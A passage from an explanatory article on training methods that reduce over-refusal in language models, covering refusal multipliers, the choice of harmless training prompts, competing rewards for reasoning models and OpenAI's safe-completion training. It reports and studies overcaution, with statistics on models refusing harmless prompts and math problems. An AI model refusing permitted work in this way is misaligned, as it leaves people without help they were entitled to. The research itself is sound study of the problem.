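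Han's results don't show how much the second limit helps, because it was barely active in the best runs. With calibrated scores, the refusal multiplier ended at or near zero. The basic reward on harmless prompts already encouraged useful answers, with a weight of 0.65 on usefulness and 0.35 on not refusing. Han also didn't use the scorer to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, arguing that scorers flag too many harmless requests and that a reward based on those classifications would push the model toward refusing everything.

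### Adding harmless prompts to the training mix

Ordinary harmless prompts help train the model to answer, but they can also loosen a limit on the average score. Suppose the earlier example had equal numbers of harmful, mis-scored harmless and ordinary prompts, and that answers to the ordinary ones correctly scored −1. Because the ordinary prompts would lower the average, the policy could answer every harmless prompt and 10% of the harmful ones and still meet the −0.6 limit. A developer who adds such prompts may need to tighten the limit or apply it to harmful prompts separately.

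The choice of harmless prompts seems to matter more than the number. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset with only 248 made from the harmless parts of their harmful prompts. The results for the uncensored Llama 3 model were:

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the hard subset of *OR-Bench* | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
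| Refusals on grade-school math problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Successful harmful requests on SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated the absurd refusals of math problems, though the model still declined more than half of the difficult harmless prompts and complied with somewhat more of the harmful ones. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a response that apologized and then gave a useful answer could count as a refusal. Safe RLHF also trains on Alpaca data, but it has a helpfulness reward that these supervised runs lacked, which may explain why Beaver rarely refused harmless prompts.

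Chen and colleagues change the training updates rather than the training examples. They find the main directions shared by gradients from harmful prompts, then remove those directions from the updates on harmless prompts that look risky. An additional loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. They report that the method mitigates over-refusal up to 14% better than the next-best method they tested and is at least as safe. But the developer must already know which training prompts are harmless and likely to be refused.

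### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to make a model examine an ambiguous request more carefully before deciding. Their method applies to models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. On harmful prompts, it rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning and for keeping the answer safe. If M is the highest harm score that a moderation model assigns across its categories, the two rewards are

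$$R_{\text{reasoning}}=\min(M_{\text{reasoning}},\,0.3), \qquad R_{\text{answer}}=1-M_{\text{answer}}$$

The cap of 0.3 is meant to stop the model from gaining by making its reasoning ever more harmful. Kim and Kumar also train on harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, specifically to prevent collapse into refusal.

Their first attempt applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. The reasoning became much more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, where answers also became less helpful. Training was stable only when they applied each reward to its own part of the response. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, then balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size that they tested, and performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method.

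This approach gives the two rewards fixed, equal weights instead of using a learned multiplier. A developer could add one, but would have to decide whether the cost model should score the reasoning. If it did, the harm penalty would punish the exploration that the other reward encourages. The harmful reasoning could also be a risk in itself if users can read it.

### Partial answers and laboratory practice

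OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, aims for the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy. Earlier safety training taught models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. With safe-completion training, a model asked about a dangerous chemical could explain the general principles without giving usable instructions.

The refusal condition helps explain why this could reduce over-refusal. Take an invented prompt with three possible responses:

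| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 2 |
| Safe partial answer | 2 | −1.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −2 |

If the policy can give only the full answer or a refusal, it refuses once λ passes 0.75. If it can also give the partial answer, it switches to that at about λ = 0.29 and doesn't refuse until λ passes 4, so λ can be wrong by a wide margin without causing a refusal. But reinforcement learning can reward a partial answer only if the model sometimes produces one and the reward model scores it above a polite refusal.

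OpenAI was already testing for both kinds of error before that. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an internal test with 588 prompts that the model should answer, 565 that it should firmly refuse and 185 that call for a softer refusal. OpenAI also measured over-refusal on *XSTest*, using both its own automated grader and the benchmark's standard GPT-4 prompt, partly because its internal grader resembled the one used in training, although the prompts were different.

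A company's refusal tests are weak evidence of how it sets the penalty, because the same scores could come from a learned multiplier, a fixed weight or a change in the training data like the one Anthropic made in 2022. It isn't clear whether any leading laboratory uses a learned multiplier.
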